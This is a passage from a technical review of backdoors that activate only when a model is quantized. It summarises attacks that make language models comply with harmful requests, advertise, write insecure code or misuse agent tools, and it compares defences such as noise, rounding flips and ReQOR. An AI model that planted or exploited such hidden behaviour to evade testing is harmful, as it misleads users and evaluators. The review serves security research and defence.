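| Refuses with an excuse | Phi-2 | 0.67% | 23% to 29% |
| Refuses with an excuse | Gemma-2b | 0.73% | 26% to 39% |

The advertising attack also worked on Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft had trained to be safe. Mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.27% at full precision to between 47% and 72% after quantization. The group concludes that safety training alone gives too little protection. But safety training isn't aimed at advertising, so this was a fairly easy case for the attacker.

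It is less clear why the attack works better on some models than others. The largest gap in secure code was 80 points for Phi-2 and 56 for StarCoder-1b. Egashira and colleagues link the difference to Phi-2's larger weights, which lead to larger scales and wider intervals (0.00075 on average, against 0.00044) and so give the attacker more room. However, the average interval is about 3% as wide as the average weight in both models, so the attacker had no more room in Phi-2 relative to the size of its weights. A comparison of only two models, which also differ in design and training data, can't show whether weight size explains the difference.

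### Switching off safety training, and surviving later changes

*Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) describes Q-Misalign, an attack that targets safety training. It produces a chat model that refuses harmful requests at full precision but answers them once quantized. The table shows how often each model complied with such requests.

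| Model | Original, full precision | Harmful model from step one, INT8 | Published model, full precision | Published model, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Chat-1.8b | 7% | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 5% | 95% | 6% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0% | 96% | 1% | 95% |

The two INT8 columns are almost the same, as expected from the interval argument, because the repair is meant to leave the quantized model unchanged. Versions aimed at 4-bit formats complied with 90% to 97% of the requests. When the group put a safety prompt with model answers before each request, the quantized models still complied at least 95% of the time.

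This kind of attack can fail when users train a downloaded model further on their own data before quantizing it, as many do, because the training moves weights out of the intervals that the attacker relied on. Small random noise can do the same. Hong and colleagues had already found that further training of a whole image classifier removed their backdoor.

Dong and colleagues tried to make the effect survive later training by placing it mainly in weights that matter for harmful answers but matter much less for ordinary tasks. They expected training on ordinary tasks to leave those weights mostly unchanged. They compared their method with that of Egashira and colleagues on InternLM2-Chat-1.8b, training both versions on a public instruction dataset and measuring compliance with harmful requests after quantization.

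| Passes through the new data | Method of Egashira and colleagues | Q-Misalign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 92% |
| 1 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% |
| 5 | 8% | 11% |

Further training weakens the effect of Q-Misalign more slowly than that of the earlier method. The difference between the two is large after one pass of training and almost gone after five. In separate tests on two models and two sets of instructions, Q-Misalign kept a success rate of 41% to 65% after further training, against 13% to 29% for the earlier method. A user who trains the model only briefly therefore can't count on having removed the problem. Dong and colleagues could target only one quantization format at a time, whereas the earlier attack covered three.

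### A stronger first step

Song, Xu and colleagues raised the success rates further in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (January 2026). Earlier attacks mostly trained the model towards one kind of answer at a time. Song and colleagues gave the model a harmful and a benign answer to the same request and trained it to widen the gap between their probabilities, favouring the harmful answer in step one and the benign one in step three.

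On four models with 1 to 3 billion weights, their best results were 86.00% for refusing harmless requests, 97.69% for complying with harmful ones and 92.40% for advertising. They also ran the two earlier methods on the same models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with ranges across INT8, FP4 and NF4.

| Planted behaviour | Egashira and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
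|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 18% to 25% | 17% to 25% | 63% to 73% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 82% to 89% | 74% to 78% | 94% to 96% |
| Advertises | 23% to 25% | 20% to 25% | 69% to 76% |

With the new attack, all three rates were between 0% and 2.5% before quantization, in both FP32 and bfloat16, so converting a model from 32 to 16 bits did not trigger the attack.

The improvement over the earlier methods may be smaller in other settings. Egashira and colleagues had themselves reached 66% to 75% for advertising on Gemma-2b, about the same as the new method's result on Llama.

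If the interval argument holds, nearly all of the gain must come from step one, because step three can't change the quantized model. An experiment on a 1-billion-weight model is consistent with this. When Song and colleagues trained only towards harmful answers in step one, the advertising rate after quantization was 27% to 45%. Adding the comparison with benign answers raised it to between 76% and 83%. With that comparison included, different versions of step three changed the rate by only about five percentage points in any format. Randomness in generating the answers or small changes to weights that the formats leave unrounded could explain these differences.

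The tampering lowered benchmark scores enough to give anyone who compared them with the original model's a reason to look more closely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally scores 62% at full precision and 60% to 62% when quantized. The attacked versions scored 58% to 59% at full precision and 55% to 59% when quantized. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model that complied with harmful requests scored 45% at full precision and about 35% when quantized, while the original scored at least 50% in every format. Both older attacks caused a similar drop after quantization.

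The figures for harmful requests may also be somewhat too high. Song and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if it contained none of a short list of refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry", so a confused or useless answer would also count as compliant.

### Translators and agents

Later work extended the attack to more specialised models. Dardini and colleagues made two translation models swap terms for friend and foe when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, neither model swapped any of these terms. After quantization to eight bits, one swapped 56% of them and the other 83%. In NF4, the figures were 82% and 85%.

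This attack was easier to notice than most because it lowered the full-precision models' BLEU scores by five to six points. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a 100-point scale. Another language model had written the test messages by filling in templates, and such regular text probably made the swap easier to learn than real messages would.

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. The backdoors require both a quantized model and an input containing a trigger. Liu and Yan first applied the method of Egashira and colleagues almost unchanged to a 4-billion-weight model. After quantization, the planted tool calls appeared in 93% to 100% of the trigger cases, but the model was no longer fit for use because it made about five tool calls on ordinary requests where one was correct.

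To fix this, Liu and Yan kept the tampering away from the layers that matter most for writing valid tool calls. They tested all 18 combinations of six models and three planted behaviours. The trigger never worked at 16-bit precision, but after quantization it worked in 76% to 100% of cases, counting only the format where it worked best for each combination. Ordinary tool use usually stayed near its original level, but fell to 71% of that level in the two worst cases.

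In one test, an agent with access to a simulated bank account read a memo that the attacker had written. The quantized agent copied private account data into an outgoing payment every time, while the same model at 16 bits never did so in 100 attempts. An agent's tool call can take effect immediately, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens.

### What the attacker needs

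The largest language model in these experiments has 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Egashira and colleagues left out models with 70 billion because they lacked the computing power, and Liu and Yan list models with 30 to 70 billion as untested. Neither group has shown that a benign version can be found for a much larger model, but there is no obvious reason why the attack should stop working, since the interval argument doesn't depend on size and a larger model has more weights to adjust.

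The attacker normally also has to control the weights that the user downloads. A stranger's modified copy is therefore a risk, but a trusted developer's original file is safe from this attack unless somebody tampers with it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a way around this requirement: the attacker supplies only a disguised adapter for a model that users already trust.

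Hong and colleagues also planted a backdoor through federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model and a server combines their updates. They simulated 100 participants, five of whom worked for the attacker. After about 350 rounds of malicious updates, the backdoor's success rate had risen from 20% to 81% in the 4-bit version of the shared model but stayed below 20% in the floating-point version.

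All the known examples come from researchers. Liu and Yan say they don't claim that any public model carries such a backdoor, and they did not release their own. The lack of known cases outside research is only weak evidence that none exist, because finding one requires testing the quantized versions. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that the popular model-sharing sites did no such testing.

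## Which quantization formats and pipelines are exposed

Egashira and colleagues' attack works on zero-shot quantization methods because the attacker can calculate how far each weight can move before it rounds differently. Optimization-based methods allow no such simple calculation, so there was some reason to hope they were safer. Their safety matters because they include the GGUF format's k-quants, which are among the most widely used methods, with more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face by 2025. Later attacks succeeded without that simple calculation. Others leave the published weights clean and tamper with the quantization tool or with an adapter that users add to the model.

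### Why k-quants have no exact intervals

In the earlier example, the weights 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 rounded to levels 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the largest weight alone set the step size. K-quants fit the step to all the weights in a sub-block. Leaving aside the offset that some k-quants use and the extra emphasis they give to large weights, the best step for a given set of levels is

step = Σ (weight × level) / Σ (level²)

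For the example, this gives a step of 5.95 / 59, or about 0.1008. If an attacker moves the second weight from 0.31 to 0.349, which was safe under plain rounding, the step rises to about 0.1028. Every restored value except the zero changes with it, and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 moves from 0.353 to 0.360. K-quants also round the steps themselves, using a scale that 256 weights share, so a change in one sub-block can affect its neighbours. How far one weight can safely move therefore depends on the final values of the others.

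In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker ignores this and calculates intervals as if the format used plain rounding. They tried to make Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, mention McDonald's after conversion to a 6-bit k-quant. With this older method, the model did so in 0.1% of its answers both before and after quantization. With their new method, the rate rose from 0.2% before quantization to 50.1% after.

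The new method replaces exact intervals with approximate ones. Each weight may move only between its original value and the value that quantization restores. If quantization turns 0.31 into 0.30, the weight can move anywhere between the two. Any such move shrinks the rounding error, so the quantization levels usually stay the same. The attacker also does not change the weights that most affect the shared scales, and about 76% to 82% of the weights remain free to move.

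The method can still go wrong. In the paper's example, two weights of −1 and 1 both round to 0. If they move to −0.2 and 0.4, both are closer to 0 than before, but the single value that fits them best is now 0.1. To measure how often this happens, the researchers randomly moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B within their ranges. The restored value changed for 1.7% of the weights at six bits and 15.1% at two bits. The user's quantized model is therefore only a close copy of the attacker's harmful model, whereas zero-shot methods reproduce that model exactly.

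Approximate intervals are also narrower than exact ones. For NF4, where the group could calculate both, they were about a quarter as wide in Qwen2.5-3B. This left less room to hide the behaviour at full precision, but there was still enough. Before quantization, the attacked model wrote secure code 78% of the time, compared with 83% for an attack with exact intervals and 69% for the original model.

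### Nine formats from one upload

Egashira and colleagues tested nine k-quant formats on three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They attacked some formats individually, then all nine with one set of weights. The combined attack is harder because the formats' ranges can conflict. If one format restores 0.31 as 0.30 and another restores it as 0.32, the weight cannot move towards both. Only about 4% of the weights had a range that suited every format. They then widened the ranges by a rule of thumb, which gave 39% of the weights some room to move but changed more of the quantized values.

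The table shows the combined attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The digit in a format's name is its main bit width, and the letters S, M and L indicate how many layers get extra bits.

| Format | Secure code, original model | Secure code, attacked | Refuses with an excuse, attacked | Mentions McDonald's, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 71.5% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Q2_K | 47.0% | 23.1% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
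| Q3_K_S | 59.4% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| Q3_K_M | 65.7% | 27.3% | 24.6% | 57.9% |
| Q3_K_L | 68.3% | 25.0% | 31.7% | 62.1% |
| Q4_K_S | 77.2% | 44.4% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| Q4_K_M | 70.1% | 36.1% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| Q5_K_S | 75.2% | 36.7% | 22.6% | 85.9% |
| Q5_K_M | 72.9% | 32.6% | 22.1% | 82.7% |
| Q6_K | 76.3% | 30.8% | 23.5% | 55.9% |

The paper's headline figures are gaps of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for advertising and 30.1 for refusals. Each gap is between the attacked model at full precision and the same model quantized in whichever format the attack affected most. In the least affected formats, the gaps were 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points.

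The gap for code also overstates the harm to a user, because the attack made the full-precision model safer than the original and because ordinary 3-bit rounding makes code less secure even without an attack. Someone who runs Q3_K_S gets secure code 59.4% of the time from the original model and 11.3% from the attacked one, a loss of 48 percentage points. The gaps for advertising and refusals don't overstate the harm in this way, because quantized copies of the original model almost never advertised or refused.

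More bits did not protect the user. When the group attacked Q6_K alone, the quantized model wrote secure code 19.0% of the time and mentioned McDonald's in 80.5% of its answers. Very few bits sometimes did, but only by ruining the model. An untampered Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on every test of general ability at Q2_K, and the group found it hard to plant anything in such a damaged model. (The same model got a perfect score for code security, presumably because it wrote no usable code for the analyser to fault.)

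The attack also switched off safety training in four small chat models. The attacked models complied with 0% to 15% of harmful requests at full precision and 75% to 94% in the Q4_K_M format.

Volunteers make most k-quant files, and a volunteer can convert a tampered model with a sound tool and upload the harmful result in good faith. Anyone who downloads the file has to trust both the volunteer and whoever published the original weights. Testing those weights at full precision would miss the planted behaviour.

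Egashira and colleagues also tried the method on two 4-bit formats outside GGUF, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. With HQQ, which fits its scales without sample data, the share of secure code fell from 88.4% at full precision to 13.0%. With GPTQ, it fell from 96.0% to 42.6%. The advertising rate was at most 1.3% with either format. The insecure-code behaviour seems to depend less on reproducing the harmful weights exactly. When they widened the ranges for k-quants until up to a quarter of the quantized values could change, the insecure code persisted but the advertising and refusals did not.

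### Outliers that erase their neighbours

*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses an outlier's effect on its block and does not depend on intervals. In the background example, adding a weight of 14.0 raised the 4-bit step to 2.0, and the other four weights became zero. An attacker who places such an outlier can choose which weights quantization will set to zero.

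*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes an attack that uses outliers to make quantization erase the weights that suppress a harmful behaviour. The model behaves well until somebody quantizes it. The attacker only needs the weights neighbouring the outliers to round to zero, and no longer has to work out which level each one will round to.

With 4-bit levels from −7 to 7, a weight rounds to zero if its magnitude is less than half a step, which is one fourteenth of the outlier, so the outlier must exceed 9.8 to erase a weight of 0.70. With 8-bit levels from −127 to 127, it must exceed 0.70 × 254, or about 178. The attack should therefore be much easier to hide at four bits than at eight.

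More sophisticated rounding does little to rescue the neighbours:

- AWQ might double the weight of 0.31 before rounding, but 0.62 is still less than half of the step of 2.0.
- GPTQ adjusts later weights to make up for earlier errors, but an adjustment inside this block also disappears unless it lifts a weight above 1.0.
- K-quants give large weights more emphasis when they fit the step, so the outlier dominates the fit.

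Zhan and colleagues report high success rates in three attack scenarios on AWQ, GPTQ and the GGUF i-quants, which use sample data to choose their values. They write that earlier attacks consistently failed on such methods, although the insecure code that appeared under GPTQ in *Mind the Gap* is a partial exception. Seo and colleagues found that Zhan's attack failed on Qwen2.5-3B in FP4, but where it worked, most of the existing defences they tried could not stop it.

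Unlike the interval attacks, this one leaves detectable outliers in the published weights. If the weights in a block of 32 follow a bell curve, the largest is usually two to three times the standard deviation. An outlier that erases most of its block at four bits has to be many times larger than that. A defender could scan the full-precision file for blocks in which one weight is far larger than the rest, without running the model or guessing the planted behaviour. Some untampered models also contain extreme weights, so a hit would justify a closer look but not prove an attack. If the model it was derived from is available, comparing the two files would show whether the outlier is new.

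### When the user picks another format

An attacker who has prepared a model for one format cannot be sure that users will choose it. The proof by Dardini and colleagues that models with the same quantized form can behave differently helps to explain why this matters. They group together all the full-precision models that a quantizer Q turns into the same quantized model as M:

E_Q(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)}

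The attacker looks for a well-behaved model in the group that contains the harmful one, but the group depends on Q. Two models that 8-bit rounding makes identical may still differ after 4-bit rounding, and the proof does not establish which of them the 4-bit version will resemble.

Dardini and colleagues measured this with the translation models that swap the terms for friend and foe. They prepared both models for INT8 only and then quantized them in other ways. The ratios in the table show how much of the INT8 success rate remained.

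| Model | Swapped at INT8 | Swapped at NF4 | Ratio, NF4 | Ratio, FP4 and INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 83.99% | 46.33% | 0.552 | 0.061 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 86.44% | 5.46% | 0.063 | 0.072 |

More than half of the effect carried over to NF4 in NLLB, but almost none did in M2M100. The effect also depended on more than bit width, since NLLB's success rate was nine times higher in NF4 than in FP4, although both use four bits. The paper lists INT4 and FP4 as separate formats, but their ratios are identical to three decimal places in all four models tested. The software may have used the same format under both names.

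The low figure for M2M100 may mean that its NF4 version failed to translate the terms, not that it was safe to use. That version had a BLEU score of 8.64 on a neutral benchmark, compared with 35.36 for NLLB's. The ratios are also uncertain because the group ran each experiment only once. NLLB's success rate at INT8 was 56% in the group's main experiment and 84% in this one.

The earlier arithmetic of many small changes suggests why the attack can fade in a different format. The attacker keeps every change in the repair inside its 8-bit interval, so 8-bit rounding erases the whole repair. The changes are not constrained to the 4-bit intervals, so the repair's total effect can survive 4-bit rounding, as an ordinary backdoor often does.

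A further test on NLLB fits this explanation. When Dardini and colleagues left the model's word representations and output layer out of the repair, the total change to the weights was about 40% smaller, and the share of swapped terms in NF4 rose from 46% to 72%. In M2M100, the same step raised the share only from 5.5% to 7.3%, so the size of the repair cannot be the only factor.

The loss of translation quality may help a defender less than the paper suggests. Its discussion reports a drop of five to six BLEU points at full precision, but its results table shows a drop of about that size between the 16-bit models and their 8-bit versions (from 22.87 to 17.32 for NLLB and from 33.42 to 27.13 for M2M100). The table has no scores for the untampered models, so it does not show whether the attack lowered quality at full precision. If the loss appears only after quantization, someone who tests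 only the published weights will not see it.

In the group's second experiment, quantization gave the models' summaries of political texts a right-wing slant. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic classifier measured a shift of 0.29 to 0.33 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.22 to 0.24 in Gemma-3-1B. The baseline was each model's own 16-bit version, which the group had repaired using left-wing texts and which may not have been neutral. When the group prepared the models for INT8 and then converted them to NF4, the slant disappeared and both models leaned slightly left.

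Choosing a format the attacker did not expect can therefore weaken an attack, but it is not a reliable defence. The attack on nine GGUF formats shows that an attacker can target many formats in advance.

### Tampering with the quantization tool

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker alters the weights before publishing them. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents QuRA, an attack that leaves the published weights untouched and tampers with the program that quantizes them. QuRA needs no influence over the model's training.

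QuRA plants a backdoor by choosing whether each weight rounds up or down. A weight of 0.31 lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and plain rounding would choose 0.3. A compromised tool can choose 0.4 instead. One such choice has little effect, but the tool can make one for every weight in the model. It looks for choices that strengthen the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, and uses the rest to keep results on ordinary inputs close to normal. It generates its own trigger and tunes the attack on the calibration data that the user supplies.

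The table gives some of the results, including accuracy under standard quantization and under QuRA. The first four rows are image classifiers. BERT, an older language model from Google, here judges whether film reviews are positive.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy at 4 bits | Attack success at 4 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits | Attack success at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.6%, 91.4% | 87.8% | 92.1%, 88.9% | 35.1% |
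| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.0%, 53.4% | 78.5% | 53.4%, 20.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64.1%, 63.2% | 100% | 65.4%, 65.0% | 83.6% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 96.4%, 97.3% | 100% | 97.5%, 97.2% | 99.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 85.3%, 84.9% | 100% | 85.9%, 85.1% | 99.2% |

At four bits, the backdoor worked in most cases and accuracy barely fell. At eight bits, each rounding choice changes a weight by less, so the attacker can alter the model less. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 8-bit ResNet-18 had a working backdoor but lost more than half of its accuracy, which any user would notice. ViT and BERT, which use the transformer design of modern language models, were vulnerable even at eight bits.

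The user has to trust the quantization program, every software library it relies on and, if a company does the conversion, that company and its staff. Inspecting the original weights would not reveal the attack, because they contain no trace of it. Even running the original model on images with the trigger would reveal little, since the trigger worked less than 4% of the time before quantization in seven of the nine combinations of image model and dataset.

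A user who still has the original weights can compare them with the quantized ones, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Plain rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, which is 0.05 in the example. If a tool that is supposed to use plain rounding turns 0.31 into 0.4, it has moved the weight by 0.09 and must be doing something else. The comparison is weaker evidence against tools based on methods like GPTQ, which also round some weights away from the nearest level for legitimate reasons. Quantizing the model again with a trusted copy of the same program, using the same settings and sample data, would be a more direct test.

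QuRA's largest targets were small by current language-model standards. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to large models, where quantization programs usually provide no gradients and only a small, general set of sample data. The tool directly distorts quantized weights to change how the model interprets particular tokens. In a content-moderation test, it lowered accuracy by up to 67.91% on samples the model had classified correctly before. In another test, models refused more than 90% of the targeted queries. General performance fell only slightly on average. As with QuRA, the original weights are clean, and the user has to trust whoever supplies or runs the tool.

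### A disguised adapter on a trusted model

A user can also end up with a backdoor after quantizing a trustworthy model with a trustworthy tool. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (November 2026) demonstrates this with QHijack-LoRA, a malicious adapter. Many people publish adapters that specialize a well-known model for a task, and users often quantize only the base model.

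The adapter exploits the rounding errors in the trusted model. In the example block, quantization changes the four weights by 0, −0.01, 0.02 and −0.04. Anyone with the public weights and the same quantization program can calculate these errors in advance. The researchers trained the adapter to answer correctly when the errors are absent and, when they are present, to give the attacker's chosen answer for one class of inputs. They used the errors from five 4-bit methods and added random variations, so that the adapter would also respond to errors from settings not used in training.

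They tested three adapters, each of which gives wrong outputs when hijacked. The first moderates content and labels a restricted category of requests as safe. The second classifies the tone of financial news and labels negative items as neutral. The third selects which software function to call and picks the wrong one. The table shows how often each adapter gave the output the attacker wanted on the targeted inputs.

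| Base model and task | Full precision | Five methods used in training | New settings of three of those methods | Other 4-bit tools | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderation | 7% | 48% to 94% | 25% to 94% | 44% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, financial news | 1% | 94% to 100% | 39% to 100% | 40% to 78% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B, function calls | 0% | 88% to 98% | 33% to 96% | 44% to 55% | 12% |

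The 7% for moderation is an ordinary error rate, since the untampered adapter makes the same mistake equally often. The attack was weak at eight bits, where the rounding errors are much smaller and the researchers had not trained the adapter to respond to them. At four bits, it also worked, though less reliably, with tools and settings that the attacker had not prepared for. It mostly did not affect other inputs. The main exception was the function-calling adapter under plain rounding, which also produced the attacker's chosen output for 14% of other requests.

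An older type of quantization-activated backdoor succeeded in at most 34% of cases when confined to an adapter. It relies on rounding the attacker's own weights, which does not happen when the user quantizes only the base model.

Merging the adapter into the model before quantization did not reliably remove the new attack. Attack success rates after merging ranged from 1.6% to 98.4% across the moderation and function-calling tests, depending on the method.

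Here the user has to trust the adapter's publisher. The base model's weights are genuine, so inspecting them reveals nothing. Testing the adapter on the full-precision model also reveals nothing unusual, and simple statistics of the adapter's weights hardly differ from those of the harmless version. For the moderation adapter, one measure of overall size was 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the harmless version.

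The researchers found a test that exposes the attack. They ran the adapter on the full-precision model and on the quantized one, gave both the same labelled questions, and counted the answers that were right before quantization and wrong afterwards. This detected malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected harmless ones in at most 4%. The questions included the kinds of decision the attacker had targeted, and a set without them could miss the attack. Users also have to repeat the test after any change to the quantization settings.

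## Detecting and repairing quantization-activated backdoors

Seo and colleagues designed their repair method, ReQOR, for a defender who has downloaded a full-precision model and quantized it with a trusted tool. The defender has both versions of the model and a few dozen harmless prompts, but no untampered copy for comparison, and does not know whether the weights contain a backdoor or what it would make the model do.

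The full-precision model is useful to a defender even though it may come from an attacker, because it has to behave well to pass its tests. The harmful behaviour then comes entirely from the difference between the full-precision and quantized weights, which the defender can calculate exactly. Making the quantized model behave more like the full-precision one should therefore weaken the backdoor, even if the defender doesn't know what the backdoor does.

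This kind of repair fails if the full-precision model is harmful too. In one of Seo and colleagues' test cases, an attacked Gemma-2-2B complied with 67% of harmful requests at full precision, and after the most thorough repair its 8-bit version still complied with 71%. The repair also leaves ordinary backdoors in place, because they are present in both the full-precision and quantized models. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) presents a method for removing both ordinary and quantization-activated backdoors from image classifiers.

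### Adding noise before rounding

The simplest defence adds a small random number to every weight before quantization. In the earlier example, the attacker's repair left the second weight at 0.349, just below the rounding boundary at 0.35. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves it past the boundary 46% of the time, and it then rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. A weight of 0.31 is four standard deviations from the boundary, so it almost always still rounds to 0.3.

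Noise therefore mostly affects the weights that the attacker moved furthest while making the full-precision model look safe. After rounding, the second weight averages about 0.346 over many tries, close to its published value. Across millions of such weights, rounding preserves much of the attacker's repair, so the quantized model also behaves well.

The noise has to match the width of the intervals, which averaged less than 0.001 in the language models that Egashira and colleagues measured. Seo and colleagues tried three noise levels on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, under the attacks of Egashira, Dong, Song and their colleagues:

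- With a standard deviation of 0.01, the models' MMLU scores fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give.
- With 0.001, the average attack success rate was below 11% for every combination of model, attack and planted behaviour. The average MMLU score changed by between −2.7 and +0.7 points, depending on the model.
- With 0.0001, the models kept their quality, but the success rate was still as high as 48% in one combination.

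Even the middle level occasionally did serious damage. In one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered the MMLU score from 60% to 32%.

In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) found no level that worked everywhere on image classifiers. When they used Hong and colleagues' attack on a 4-bit ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed above 96% at all three levels. That attack doesn't confine a later repair to fixed intervals, so it may depend less on weights near interval edges.

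### Changing how particular weights round

A defender can choose which weights to round the other way instead of relying on chance. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried this on a ResNet-18 that contained the two-stage backdoor of Ma and colleagues. Flipping the 10% of roundings with the largest errors cut the attack success rate to nearly zero at both eight and four bits.

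Weights with large rounding errors are good candidates for rounding the other way, for two reasons. First, they lie near the edges of their intervals, where an attacker's repair tends to leave the weights it has moved. Second, the change does little damage because it barely increases the error. Rounding 0.349 up to 0.4 instead of down to 0.3 raises the error from 0.049 to 0.051, whereas doing the same to 0.31 raises it from 0.01 to 0.09.

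At four bits, however, these simple flips made accuracy erratic and sometimes lowered it sharply. Li and colleagues therefore developed EFRAP, which learns flips that favour large errors but keep each layer's output on clean images close to the original. It needs only 1% of the clean data and no labels.

QVec, the method of Yang and colleagues, seems different at first. It measures how quantization shifts the weights, moves the full-precision weights a little in the opposite direction, and quantizes the result. If W is the published model and Q(W) its quantized version, then

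shift δ = Q(W) − W

corrected model W′ = W − α × δ

where α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.3, the example block changes as follows:

| Published weight | Normally rounds to | Shift δ | Corrected weight | Now rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 0.349 | 0.3 | −0.049 | 0.364 | 0.4 |
| −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.048 | 0.0 |
| −0.04 | 0.0 | 0.04 | −0.052 | −0.1 |

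Yang and colleagues describe δ as a "malicious task vector", a direction in which moving the weights turns good behaviour bad. A simpler description may be that QVec also flips the rounding of the weights with the largest errors. With evenly spaced levels, a weight's rounding changes only if its error is larger than half a step divided by 1 + α, which is 0.038 in the example. If errors are spread evenly, α = 0.3 flips about 23% of all weights.

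One of their experiments fits this account. When they shuffled the values of δ within each layer, so that large corrections no longer went to weights with large errors, the best result required an α of about 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.4.

Two other methods for language models work on the same weights. FlipGuard modifies a fixed share of the weights with the largest errors. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuantGuard, which learns from a small set of sample data which roundings to reverse, while keeping the model's outputs and weights close to the original. It adjusts the model before quantization, so the user can then quantize it with any standard tool. In the paper's tests on six language models, QuantGuard reduced attack success to about the level of untampered models.

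The defences vary widely in how much they affect model quality. Seo and colleagues applied QVec with α = 0.3 and FlipGuard with a share of 15% to their four attacked models. QVec lowered the average MMLU score by 4.9 to 11.4 points, and FlipGuard lowered it by 0.4 to 2.9. QuantGuard changed it by −0.3 to +1.4 points.

On untampered models, QVec lowered scores by less than one point. Attacked models probably have more weights near the edges of their intervals, so the same α flips more of them. Some of QVec's successes also damaged the model. In both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B with Song and colleagues' attack on safety training, QVec reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero but also reduced MMLU accuracy to 25%.

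A fixed α puts QVec at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues tune α for each model and reject values that reduce accuracy too much. In their own test on an 8-bit Gemma-2B, QVec cut the rate of McDonald's mentions from 92.9% to 0.07%, while MMLU fell only from 39.3% to 38.2%. In NF4, it removed the mentions equally well but lowered MMLU from 38.9% to 31.9%.

Neither EFRAP nor QVec was consistently better on image classifiers. Yang and colleagues tested both on 4-bit MobileNetV2 models. In one Tiny ImageNet case, the attack success rate was 39% with EFRAP and 2% with QVec. In a CIFAR-10 case, it was 1% with EFRAP and 11% to 14% with QVec.

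### Repairing what each layer computes

A defender can also leave the quantized weights alone and correct each layer's activations, the values it produces. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (2024) introduced a defence for image classifiers that does this by bringing the quantized model's activations closer to those of the full-precision model.

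The comparison is harder for language models because each layer receives the output of the one before it and each new token depends on earlier ones, so small differences build up as the model runs. If the tenth layers of the two versions give different outputs, the tenth layer may have changed, or it may have received different inputs.

ReQOR separates these causes by giving both versions of a layer the same input. Seo and colleagues run the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, let it generate up to 16 tokens for each, and record what enters every layer. For each recorded input x, they calculate the output of the full-precision layer, f_F(x), and of the quantized layer, f_Q(x). The difference is

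c(x) = f_F(x) − f_Q(x)

Each difference is a list of numbers, often thousands long. The next step is a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions in which these lists vary most. ReQOR keeps a chosen number of directions, places them in a matrix B, and restores the part of the difference that lies along them:

repaired output = f_Q(x) + c(x) B Bᵀ

Suppose a layer has two outputs. For some input, the full-precision layer gives (1.0, 2.0) and the quantized layer gives (0.4, 1.9), so the difference is (0.6, 0.1). If the main direction is the first coordinate, ReQOR adds back the 0.6 but not the 0.1, so the repaired output is (1.0, 1.9).

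The repaired model doesn't need the full-precision layers when it runs. For these layers, the difference depends linearly on the input, so ReQOR can calculate the correction once and store it as a small adapter next to the quantized weights. This requires no training or harmful examples.

The table shows how ReQOR and the other methods performed on Qwen2.5-3B. The attack success rates are averages over INT8, NF4 and FP4. The MMLU changes are relative to the undefended quantized models and are averages over all the attacks tested.

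| Defence | Egashira and colleagues' attack: harmful requests | Song and colleagues' attack: harmful requests | Song and colleagues' attack: unneeded refusals | MMLU change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 0 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.1% | −0.5 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 0.0% | 33.1% | 8.0% | +1.1 |
| FlipGuard | 0.0% | 22.7% | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| QVec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | −5.6 |
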